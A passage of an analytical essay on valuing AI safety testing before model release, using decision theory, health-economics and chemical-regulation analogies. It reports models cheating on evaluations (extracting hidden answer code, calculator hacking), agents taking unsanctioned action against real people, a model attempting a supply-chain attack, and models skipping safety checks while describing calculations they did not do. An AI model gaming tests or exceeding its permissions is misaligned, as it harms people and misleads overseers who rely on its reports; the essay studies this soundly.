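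Developers could try to forecast how quickly such findings will decay, but a forecast can go out of date almost as fast as the findings themselves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates of the longest hacking task that models can reliably complete, measured by how long it would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the earlier projections. Over the 14-month life of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length would grow to about 3.4 times its starting value at the first rate and about eight times at the second.

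Findings that a model *can* do something should last longer, because successors rarely lose abilities. This matters for the $394m, which assumes that "safe" and "dangerous" findings decay at the same rate. Suppose that "dangerous" always carries over to later models, while "safe" lapses immediately. If the developer would release all six models without further evidence, the finding is worth the full $1.2bn, because only "dangerous" would have changed its decisions. For a developer that would otherwise withhold its models, only "safe" changes anything, and the finding is useful for just one release. Rapid progress therefore reduces the value of testing most for cautious developers. (New safeguards could make a "dangerous" finding out of date too.)

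### Methods that carry over to later models

A testing method can remain useful after its results are out of date. By April 2026, AISI had tested at least nine models on the cyber range The Last Ones, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Most of those results soon no longer described the best models available, but the range was still useful.

Suppose the developer's researchers could invent a method that always showed whether a model was dangerous, and that worked on all six releases. The method would be worth $1.2bn before running costs, even if the researchers learned nothing about one model from testing another. If the developer applied the one-release ceiling of $200m to this research, it would reject a $500m project worth more than twice its cost. When research produces a method rather than a single result, the ceiling should cover every model the method can test, not only the models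 one result describes.

Test methods also become outdated, though usually more slowly. In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. Zero Energy, a range that took five months to design, build and secure, was meant to solve this problem. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin). Developers can still use the range to check whether a model has passed a particular threshold, but not to measure how far the strongest models exceed it.

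A method can also fail because models learn to exploit it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standing set of software tasks. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement depended so heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating that the tasks no longer gave a clear result. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

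The 80% test is worth $122m per release, or $732m over six releases if its detection rate stays the same. If this kind of decay lowered the rate by 10 percentage points at each release, from 80% for the first model to 30% for the sixth, the total would be $432m. The sixth use would be worth $22m and a seventh only $2m.

General-purpose software seems to last longest. AISI released Inspect, its framework for building and running tests, in 2024 and was still adding to it in 2026. Inspect's value depends on the tests people build with it, but it makes each new test cheaper, and that saving is worth more when tests need frequent replacement.

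### Learning from the release itself

Developers also learn about a model by releasing it. If they can withdraw the model when something goes wrong, what they learn this way may replace some of the testing they would otherwise do before release.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies this with a model that has two periods. A society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period. Adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Wider adoption in the first period makes it more likely that any harm shows up before the second. With full adoption, harm is certain to show up. If μ is the chance that AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period, full adoption followed by withdrawal if harm appears has an expected payoff of:

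b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above gives a plus.) Without the chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if μ is below the lower threshold b/d. So it can make sense to accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

The result changes if adoption is irreversible. Society then has to keep whatever it adopted in the first period, even after discovering the harm, so it may prefer to adopt AI only partly at first.

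The release decision fits this model if b is $400m and d is $4,400m, so that a dangerous release loses a net $4bn per period. The table weights both periods equally. In each case, the EVPI is the value of learning the truth before the first period.

| Chance of danger | Best first release if it can be withdrawn | EVPI | Best first release if it cannot | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Everyone | $40m | Everyone | $80m |
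| 5% | Everyone | $200m | 95% of users | $400m |
| 1 in 11 | Everyone | $364m | Half of users | $636m |
| 15% | Everyone | $600m | Nobody | $680m |
| 20% | Nobody | $640m | Nobody | $640m |

At a 5% chance of danger, being able to withdraw the model halves the value of testing it first. At 20%, the option to withdraw makes no difference, because the developer wouldn't release the model with or without it.

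The 15% row is alarming because a developer that could withdraw the model would release it to everybody, accepting an expected loss of $260m in the first period for an expected gain of $340m in the second. It would take a 15% chance of causing $4bn of harm, partly to see whether the harm occurred. Withdrawing the model would prevent a second $4bn loss but wouldn't undo the first. Gans mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation and job losses, where a society can often notice the problem and change course.

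The value of testing first depends mostly on how much harm occurs before the withdrawal takes effect. In the original one-period example, suppose the first signs of danger appeared after $200m of harm and the developer could withdraw the model at once. Testing first would then be worth 0.05 × $200m = $10m, instead of $200m. If the withdrawal failed half the time, for example because users had copied the weights, the average harm would be $2.1bn and testing first would be worth $105m. If a single attack without warning caused the whole $4bn loss, withdrawing the model afterwards would not reduce the harm, and the ceiling would stay at $200m.

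Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans. In their model, a disaster may arrive at any time, and each quiet month makes it less likely that one is coming. If λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, the believed chance μ changes at the rate:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

For example, if a disaster would arrive after one year on average, a quiet year lowers the chance of a coming disaster from 5% to 1.9%. This happens no matter how widely society has adopted the technology, so society can learn by waiting. After a disaster, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

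Acemoglu and Lensman also find that adoption should often be slower when the technology improves faster. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also means that a short delay sacrifices less relative to the benefits still to come. In the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), they specify that this result holds when the damages are large.

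The disagreement is about how people learn whether AI is safe. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's approach "lab learning" because it assumes that society can evaluate AI's safety without adopting it. They say they made this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Both sides are probably right about some dangers. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and discovered that it could break into a hardened network. But OpenAI badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 and learned the true rate only after release.

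*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by doing, which is risky because the technology is irreversible, with learning by waiting, which delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint today preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper nevertheless concludes, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems was premature, because those systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot from building them. The absence of harm is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, because a release with a 5% chance of disaster will turn out fine 95% of the time.

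*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues that regulators often can't predict what industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. It studies rules that work under any learning process and relates them to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology under supervision. Under such rules, if a developer becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. For the release decision, the equivalent would be a small supervised release that the developer could still withdraw.

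Laboratory testing also carries risk. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets the software that other people's systems depend on. An analyst comparing testing before release with learning from the release should therefore include the harm that the tests might cause. If a test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the full $4bn loss, its expected cost would rise by $4m.

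## When findings do not change the decision or rivals react to them

In most of the calculations so far, the developer acts on what it learns. Suppose instead that it has promised investors a launch date and will release the model whatever the tests show. Even if the clairvoyant said "dangerous", it would release the model and lose $4bn. Its expected payoff is $180m with or without the information, so its EVPI and its spending ceiling are both zero.

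The formula gives zero because a committed developer has only one option. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) proves that the EVPI depends on how closely the best decision follows the costs. In the release decision, releasing costs −$400m if the model is safe and $4,000m if it is dangerous, so the best decision is to release only if it is safe. The covariance between the cost of releasing and the best decision is −$209m. Its absolute value, $209m, is an upper bound on the EVPI, which is $200m. If the best decision is the same in both states, the covariance is zero, so knowing the costs is worthless.

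An EVPI of zero can also mean that the decision is easy. Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) prove in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* that full information is worthless exactly when a single action is best in every state that might occur. The model with an embarrassing fault met this condition because it earned money either way. The condition fails here because withholding a dangerous model would save $4bn, so the EVPI is zero only because of the developer's promise. Without the promise, the same finding would be worth $200m, so the promise costs the developer $200m once the truth is available.

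A developer committed to releasing a model could use the zero value of information as an excuse. It could correctly say that testing would waste money because it will release the model anyway, then cite the lack of bad test results as a reason to release. A better procedure is to calculate the ceiling as if the developer were free to choose, and count the difference as a cost of the commitment. A regulator could also use the finding to block the release, or customers could refuse to buy the model.

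Commitments are usually a matter of degree. If the developer has signed contracts and would owe $1bn for cancelling them, a warning saves it $3bn instead of $4bn, and perfect information is worth $150m. The value reaches zero only when the penalty is as large as the loss from the disaster.

### When the current choice is already wrong

At a 20% chance of danger, releasing has an expected value of 0.8 × $400m − 0.2 × $4,000m = −$480m. Withholding is better, and the EVPI is 0.8 × $400m = $320m. But a developer may be planning to release anyway, perhaps because its managers don't believe a vague estimate of 20%. If proof of danger would still stop them, perfect information removes a 20% chance of losing $4bn and is worth $800m, two and a half times the $320m ceiling.

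The proof of the ceiling has not failed. It compares an informed choice with the *best* choice available now, and this developer isn't making the best choice. Bi and colleagues give the general result. Let V* be the expected payoff with perfect information, V₀ that of the best option now, and V(k) that of the option k which the developer would actually take. No study can produce an expected payoff above V*, so:

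Gain over the current choice ≤ V* − V(k) = (V* − V₀) + (V₀ − V(k))

The first bracket is the EVPI, here $320m, and the second is the shortfall of the current choice, here $480m. The cautious developer in an earlier example, which withheld a model with only a 5% chance of danger, had a shortfall of $180m and could gain up to $380m.

| What the developer does | 5% danger, now | 5% danger, truth known | 20% danger, now | 20% danger, truth known |
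|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases whatever it learns | $180m | $180m | −$480m | −$480m |
| Releases unless it sees proof of danger | $180m | $380m | −$480m | $320m |
| Always takes the best option | $180m | $380m | $0 | $320m |

Health economists call the second bracket the value of implementation. "The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information" (Elisabeth Fenwick, Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher, 2008) separates what a health system would gain by acting on existing evidence from what it would gain by collecting more. In the table, getting the developer to act on the existing 20% estimate is worth $480m without any new research. With a 5% estimate, better implementation is worth nothing today because releasing is already the best choice, but it is worth $200m if research finds the truth.

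Whether the larger number justifies a larger budget depends on who is paying. Suppose a programme costs $500m and reveals the truth. The developer shouldn't buy it, because it would be $180m better off withholding the model without paying for the answer. An outside funder who cares about everyone's losses but can't stop the release could reasonably pay, because the programme would be worth $300m more than it cost, provided the developer would act on the result. The same reasoning explains why, at a 30% chance of danger, society stood to gain $1.2bn from informing a developer that was going to release.

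A bad baseline can also make research look better than it is. Bi and colleagues tested rules for deciding when a laboratory should take follow-up measurements. In one analysis, a rule appeared to gain about 0.0055 units of value per case when compared with a reference action from the rule's own construction, but it lost about 0.0008 compared with the best fixed plan. An evaluation team may be making the same mistake if it measures its results against releasing everything when the company would not have done that.

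### Findings that only some people use

The population EVPI has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it multiplies the value of a finding by the number of decisions it *could* inform. Grimm, Dixon and Stevens, in *Are we over-estimating the value of further research?*, reviewed 29 health studies that reported a population EVPI. In 27 of them, the analysts made no adjustment for uptake, in effect assuming that every eligible patient would get the treatment the research favoured. The other two assumed uptake of 67% for a breast cancer drug and 64% for blood-clot prevention after hip replacement. Neither allowed uptake to grow over time, although new treatments usually spread gradually through the National Health Service.

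Grimm and colleagues accept that an upper bound can assume full uptake, since that is the best case. But they object that it may be unreachable, in which case the result can drastically overstate what research is worth. If only three of the five companies with similar models would act on a finding, its value to society falls from $1bn to $600m.

Research can also change uptake. The hip replacement study assumed that 50% of patients would get the recommended treatment on current evidence, against the 64% with perfect information. An increase in uptake can push the value of research above the ceiling. Suppose the five companies each face a 20% chance of danger, and three would release today while two would withhold. After a conclusive finding, four would act on it and one would release regardless. Their combined expected payoff would rise from −$1,440m to $800m, a gain of $2,240m, compared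 with $1,600m for five times the EVPI. The excess comes from companies that were ignoring the evidence they already had.

It is hard to predict who will be persuaded, so these uptake figures for AI companies would be rough guesses. But assuming 100% uptake is probably a worse guess.

### Safety checks that nobody runs

A finding can't change a decision if the decision-maker never looks at it. This increasingly applies to AI models as well as managers, because models are carrying out more tasks by themselves. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SAFE to test whether models look for such evidence.

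Each scenario puts the model in charge of deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. It can inspect the safety evidence first or deploy without inspecting. If it inspects, it learns of a problem and chooses whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. Tafveez created 900 scenarios by varying the chance of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and how the evidence was presented, and ran each scenario five times.

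| Model | Inspected the evidence | When the problem was negligible | When it was severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

Under these payoffs, if every problem would cause a failure, inspecting is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, or 15 points at 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. (At 70%, halting without inspecting would be better than deploying, but the model can't do that in the first stage. The 105 points are therefore an EVPI of 30 plus the 75 points by which deploying falls short of halting.) A model that maximised its points would skip the inspection if it deducted 30 points and the chance of a problem was 10%, but would inspect if it deducted 60 points and the chance was 70%.

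The models responded much less than this to the probability. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.8 inspected nearly always. Yet the models described an expected-value calculation in almost all of their explanations. The comparison is rough, because a negligible problem wouldn't cause a failure, but it suggests that the models weren't doing the calculation they described.

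The cost of inspecting mattered far more. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no obligations. When it cost 60 points, Opus 4.8 inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%. Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence because knowing about a problem would oblige them to fix it, as people sometimes do. They mostly did not. When inspection was free but o3 had a duty to fix problems, it inspected 40% of the time if the project might also be delayed or cancelled, and 86% of the time if cancellation was ruled out. The threat to the launch seems to have deterred o3 more than the duty did.

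The models usually acted well once they had checked. When the finding called for a halt, both Claude models halted every time, GPT-5.5 in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. For o3, a developer would probably gain more by making the check compulsory than by improving it. SAFE gives the model an explicit choice with the costs and payoffs written out, so it doesn't test whether a model would think of checking by itself.

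People may also stop investigating when an AI gives them part of the answer. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this mathematically, without human data. A decision-maker receives free advice from an AI, decides how much further investigation to pay for, and then acts. In their example, the decision-maker is a doctor choosing whether to treat a patient.

| Patient's condition | Chance | Payoff from treating |
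|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating a patient always has a payoff of zero. Without the AI, the doctor investigates and gets an average payoff of 0.364 from the treatment decision, before subtracting 0.244 for effort. With the AI, which identifies severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients without further tests. In the other 90% of cases, the chance of harm has risen to two-thirds, so further tests no longer seem worth the effort and the doctor treats nobody. The average payoff from treatment falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because the doctor no longer finds the low-risk patients who would have benefited.

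The doctor is better off, since the effort has fallen to zero and the net payoff has risen from 0.120 to 0.300. The patients don't share that saving and are worse off. The ceiling still holds, because perfect information would be worth 0.6, but adding a good, free test can make the decision worse.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two states, whatever the payoffs, under a broad class of investigation costs. The release decision as written has two states, so it avoids the problem. But a real developer has to distinguish between several kinds of danger, and an automated screen that reliably caught one of them could lead the developer's staff to skip the slower audit that would have caught the others. Chen and colleagues recommend that companies track both how much checking people still do after receiving AI advice and how good their final decisions are.

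### Rivals who learn from the same finding

The decisions so far have left out other companies, except as beneficiaries of the research. Competition can make information valuable to a company even when it is useless to everyone else, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in his 1971 paper "The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity". A trader who learns tomorrow's price today can make a fortune, but the money comes from other traders and the economy produces nothing extra. Much of what Ronald Howard's bidding company would have gained from knowing the rival bid would likewise have come from the rival or the client. A developer's EVPI for learning about its competitors can therefore be far higher than society's.

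Information can also do harm if rivals see it and react. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a research capability, x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The better performer is more likely to win:

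Pr(i wins) = e^(m(xᵢ − sᵢ)) / (e^(m(xᵢ − sᵢ)) + e^(m(xⱼ − sⱼ)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When it is low, luck matters a lot, and when it is very high, the better performer almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity. Each side therefore maximises:

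uᵢ = sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

If the two sides know they are equally capable, solving this gives a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. More enmity or a more decisive race means less safety. The next table shows the solutions to the same equations for unequal rivals who know each other's capability, with an enmity of 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster if luck matters (m = 3) | Chance of disaster in a decisive race (m = 10) |
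|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |

Learning the gap can therefore help or hurt, because rivals compete less when they find they are far apart but cut corners on safety when they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when the states know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know each other's as well. They find that making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private, except when the race is highly decisive.

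The exception is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1.9 and enmity is again 0.9. If neither side knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 40%, because a leader with a small advantage then knows exactly how far it can cut safety and still stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, says that openness is harmful only under high decisiveness.

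Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of information that might have slowed a race. They cite a remark by Albert Einstein, published in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Fear of Germany, which was actually far behind, helped drive the project.

This model is about information on capability, whereas the ceiling concerns information on danger, but the same test often reveals both. When an evaluator announces that a model can break into a well-defended network, competitors learn how far behind they are. If that led one rival to rush, and raised the chance of a $4bn disaster from its own model by five percentage points, expected harm would rise by $200m. That would cancel society's whole gain from perfect information about the first model. If the rival instead recognised that its own model had the same fault and withheld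 that model, the finding would be worth more than $200m.

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the research leaves the state of the world unchanged, so it doesn't cover cases where a rival reacts to the findings. It still covers findings that the developer keeps secret, but then nobody else can learn from them or check them. As a compromise, the developer could tell competitors about a specific hazard and how to test for it, without publishing the scores that show who is ahead.

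How decisive the AI race is remains a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, because the path from capability to success is clearer. Much of today's competition between language models seems to fit that description, which would make openness about capabilities riskier. But the leader changes every few months, so a small advantage doesn't seem to settle the race for good.

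### When safety research leads to a worse release

Some people in AI safety worry that their work could increase risk even without rivals. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safe, but not all, with little loss of performance. Everyone learns how to use it. The question is whether the systems people then build and release are always safer.

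They may not be, because a company decides whether to release a model based on its own losses. The developer that bears a tenth of the $4bn releases whenever the chance of danger is below 50%, while society would prefer it to release only when the chance is below 1 in 11. Suppose the chance starts at 60%, so the model stays unreleased, and safety researchers then halve that chance.

| Chance of danger | Developer's choice | Expected payoff for the developer | Expected payoff for society |
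|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Withhold | $0 | $0 |
| 30%, after the research | Release | $160m | −$920m |
| 5%, after much better research | Release | $360m | $180m |

The research halved the danger, which persuaded the developer to go ahead with the release while the risk was still too high for it to be worthwhile, leaving society $920m worse off. Any improvement that leaves the chance of harm between 1 in 11 and 1 in 2 also makes society worse off.

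An honest test can also leave society worse off. If the developer ran the 80% test at a 60% chance of danger, a model that passed would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous. The developer would release it and gain $96m per model tested, while society would lose $336m. A perfect test would avoid this loss because the developer would release only safe models.

One reply is that the developer may have planned to release the model anyway. If the chance of danger starts at 30%, this developer is already releasing, and halving that chance to 15% saves society $660m. The worry applies only when danger is stopping the developer from releasing, and competition makes that less likely.

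Safety may also be a matter of degree. The example assumes a dangerous model does the same harm however much work has gone into it. If the research that halved the chance of disaster also cut the damage from $4bn to below about $930m, society would gain from the release. Such a reduction in damage is plausible for faults such as bad advice, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage.

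A third reply is that companies would do much of this research themselves, because they can't sell a product that keeps failing. If so, outside researchers change the release date less than the table implies, but they also add less safety, so this reply weakens the case for their work as well as the case against it.

The most convincing reply is that the harm comes from the gap between the developer's threshold and society's. A developer liable for the full $4bn would withhold the model at a 30% chance of danger, and would still withhold it if it passed the 80% test and the chance fell to 25%. The research would then cost society only what the researchers spent on it.

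## Setting a research budget with the ceiling in its place

Given these limits, the ceiling is useful in setting a budget only for rejecting measurement studies that cost more than any answer could be worth. To decide how much to spend, the developer has to compare particular studies. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Separate measurement from mitigation, because the ceiling applies only to measurement. Value mitigation by how much it raises the expected payoff, and value a project that does both as a whole.
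2. List the decisions that a finding could change. Count later releases only as far as the finding is likely to hold for them.
3. Calculate the EVPI of those decisions for every probability and payoff that the evidence allows, including the break-even probability.
4. Reject a measurement study if it costs more than the highest EVPI in that range.
5. For each remaining study, estimate how often it would give the wrong answer, how long it would take and what it would cost. Choose the study with the largest ENBS, or none if every ENBS is negative.

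In the release decision, suppose the developer's advisers put the chance of danger between 1% and 30%, the gain from a safe release between $300m and $500m, and the loss from a dangerous one between $2bn and $10bn. The EVPI then ranges from $20m to $476m. Under step four, the developer would reject a $500m programme but not a $250m one, which the earlier single estimate of $200m ruled out. With a range this wide, the developer can reject very few programmes, which seems right when nobody knows the inputs more precisely.

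These steps don't count the value of discovering hazards that nobody has listed, so a developer should probably set aside some money for exploratory testing without requiring it to pass step four.

### What delay costs

Testing can delay a release, so step five has to include the cost of the delay. Suppose the 80% test, whose EVSI is $122m, costs $30m and delays the release long enough to lose 5% of the gain. A safe model then earns $380m instead of $400m. Only safe models that pass the test lose this $20m, and they make up 85.5% of all models, so the delay costs 0.855 × $20m = $17.1m on average.

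ENBS = $122m − $17.1m − $30m = $74.9m

The test is worth running. But if the delay destroyed 40% of the gain, the average loss would be 0.855 × $160m = $136.8m, and even a free test would leave the developer $14.8m worse off. The earlier argument that free information can't hurt applies only when the information arrives at once, because ignoring a late result doesn't recover the time spent waiting for it.

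A short delay may be enough to lose 40% of the gain. If a model earned money evenly for 60 days, roughly the gap between recent versions of Claude Opus, and nothing after its successor arrived, a 24-day delay would be enough. This assumes the successor's date stayed the same.

Delay lowers the ceiling too. If waiting loses 40% of the gain, even perfect information is worth only 0.95 × $240m − $180m = $48m. To calculate this lower ceiling, the developer needs to know how long a study takes but not how accurate it is. If waiting loses more than about 53% of the gain, no study is worth running, even a free one.

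Suppose the developer has two other studies to choose from. A quick screen flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, costs $3m and causes no delay. A long audit flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, costs $60m and loses 15% of the gain. The table gives the ENBS of each study at four probabilities that the model is dangerous.

| Study | 1% | 5% | 1 in 11 | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
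| Quick screen | −$3m | $79m | $179m | −$3m |
| 80% test | −$50m | $75m | $208m | −$30m |
| Long audit | −$98m | $57m | $215m | $106m |

At 5%, the least accurate study is the best buy by a small margin. At 30%, the developer would withhold the model if it ran no test, and only the long audit is accurate enough to change that decision.

The developer could also combine studies. At 5%, it could run the quick screen on every model and the 80% test only on the one in eight that the screen flags. If the two tests' errors are independent, the combination has an ENBS of about $84m, more than any single study.

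### Chemical tests that take years

Chemical regulators face the same trade-off. The main American inventory lists more than 86,000 chemicals, and scientists have studied only a small fraction in detail. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) combines the uncertainty, duration and cost of testing in one calculation. It measures the cost of delay as the difference between what a test's results would be worth immediately and what they would be worth when they arrive.

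Their example compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Initial estimates of its toxicity span a factor of ten million. Test A takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the span to a factor of 10,000. Test B takes five years, costs $5m and narrows it to a factor of 100.

Hagiwara and colleagues estimate the value of the tests for two kinds of decision-maker. A benefit-risk decider minimises the total cost to society, which is the harm to health plus the cost of reducing exposure. A target-risk decider ignores the cost of control and reduces exposure whenever the risk is clearly above a target, here a one-in-ten-million lifetime chance of death.

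| Value before the price of the test | Benefit-risk decider | Target-risk decider |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, immediately | $11.6bn | $36.8bn |
| Test A, immediately | $9.8bn | $31.4bn |
| Test A, after one year | $7.0bn | $28.9bn |
| Test B, immediately | $11.3bn | $36.7bn |
| Test B, after five years | −$2.3bn | $23.1bn |

For the benefit-risk decider, waiting for Test B is worse than not testing. On current evidence this decider would cut exposure by 73% immediately, and waiting leaves people exposed for another five years. Even perfect information would be worth −$2.0bn if it took that long. An official who only compared Test B's $5m price with the $11.6bn ceiling would have approved it.

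The figures are illustrative, and the slower test sometimes has the higher ENBS. When the initial uncertainty is a hundred times smaller, the benefit-risk decider's ENBS is $696m for Test B, the slower test, and $646m for Test A.

Hagiwara and colleagues also divide each test's ENBS by its price to get a return on investment. This ratio suits an agency with a fixed budget and thousands of chemicals to check, because a thousand runs of Test A cost the same as one run of Test B. But it can mislead a developer choosing one test for one model. If the chance of danger is 1 in 11, the quick screen returns about $60 for each dollar spent and the 80% test about $7, but the developer would be $29m better off with the 80% test.

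### Developers with a risk threshold

The target-risk decider never loses by waiting for a test. It can act only when it is confident that the risk is above or below the target, meaning that the target lies outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range of its estimates. In the example, it can't reach that confidence without testing, so it is better off with a late result than with no result.

A developer whose safety framework sets a threshold may be in the same position. If the framework forbids releasing any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, the developer has to withhold a model at 5% and earns nothing. A model that passes the 80% test has only a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can release it. With the $30m cost and the 5% loss from delay, the test's ENBS is $255m instead of $75m. Even if the delay lost 40% of the gain, the ENBS would be $135m.

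If the threshold were 1%, the same test would be worthless, because it would only bring the chance down to 1.2%. The long audit would bring it down to 0.3% and have an ENBS of $237m. A developer with a threshold should therefore find out which studies could get a model under it before comparing their costs. It will often have reason to buy slower, more accurate tests than a developer that goes by average payoffs.

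With the 2% threshold, as with the cautious developer earlier, $180m of the test's value comes from removing an obstacle the developer created. That seems reasonable if the threshold protects against errors in the 5% or $4bn figures. If it doesn't, changing the threshold would be cheaper than testing.

What happens while the evidence is unclear also matters. The target-risk decider leaves the chemical uncontrolled, so people remain exposed. Two frameworks could use the same threshold and tests and still lead to opposite decisions about an uncertain model. One that requires proof of safety keeps the model off the market, while one that requires extra safeguards only after proof of danger allows its release.

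Research may never produce proof. In the chemical example, the target-risk decider still can't decide in 69% of cases after Test A and 36% after Test B. When Hagiwara and colleagues made people's exposure uncertain as well, even perfect knowledge of toxicity left 84.5% of cases undecided. A developer could have the same problem if it learned exactly what its model can do but not how people will use it.

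### Releasing a model only as part of a study

Health payers can also fund a treatment only for patients who take part in research on it. Chalkidou, Lord and colleagues (2008) argue in *Evidence-based decision making* that this is appropriate for a treatment that could be cost-effective, provided the value of keeping options open offsets the losses from delaying its wider use.

A developer could do something similar by releasing a model to a tenth of its customers, monitoring what happens and then deciding about the rest. Suppose that this always reveals whether the model is dangerous, and that the slower rollout loses 5% of the gain. If harm is proportional to the number of customers, a dangerous model costs $400m during the study. Before its direct costs, the study is worth:

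0.95 × $380m − 0.05 × $400m − $180m = $161m

If a single malicious customer could cause the whole $4bn loss, the study would be worth −$19m. This kind of release is therefore much better suited to faults that harm users one at a time, such as bad medical advice, than to a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack.

### When a full analysis costs too much

Comparing several study designs takes skilled staff, and for a small study the analysis could cost more than the study. Meltzer and colleagues describe simpler methods for health research that don't require a full model of the disease and its treatment.

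Their "no modeling" approach works when a clinical trial has measured all the health effects and costs that matter, and has followed patients until the treatments no longer differ. The analyst draws patients at random from the trial's records, allowing repeats, to make thousands of new samples of the same size, and calculates the EVPI from these as in the earlier simulations. "Limited modeling" adds one simple component, usually an estimate of how long patients survive. Meltzer and colleagues found 18 published applications, split evenly between the two approaches.

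A developer could use the first approach for faults that are common and show up quickly. For example, a company that has piloted a refund assistant may have a record of what each conversation cost or saved. But the developer couldn't use it to value research on catastrophes, because there is no such record for them.

When almost nothing is known about the treatments, Meltzer and colleagues suggest using the total burden of the disease as an upper bound on the value of research. The equivalent for a developer is the expected regret of releasing, which is the chance of a hazard multiplied by its loss. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of what the release would earn. Like the EVPI, this bound is most useful when it is low. If a fault has a 0.1% chance of costing $20m, no study of it for this release can be worth more than $20,000.

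Public funders also have to choose whose decisions to count. British analyses typically count only patients in the United Kingdom, who are less than 1% of the world's population, though research done there usually helps patients elsewhere. Meltzer and colleagues note that this can severely underestimate the research's global value. A government that valued safety tests only by the harm they prevented at home would make the same mistake, since many models have users worldwide.

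### How long to pause before deployment

So far, this section has treated delay only as a loss, but a developer can use the time to make its model safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how long to wait before launching an AI system far more capable than people. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive. It assumes that before launch they have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch raises this to 1,400 years through better medicine, while a failed one kills everybody.

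If p₀ is the chance of failure today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

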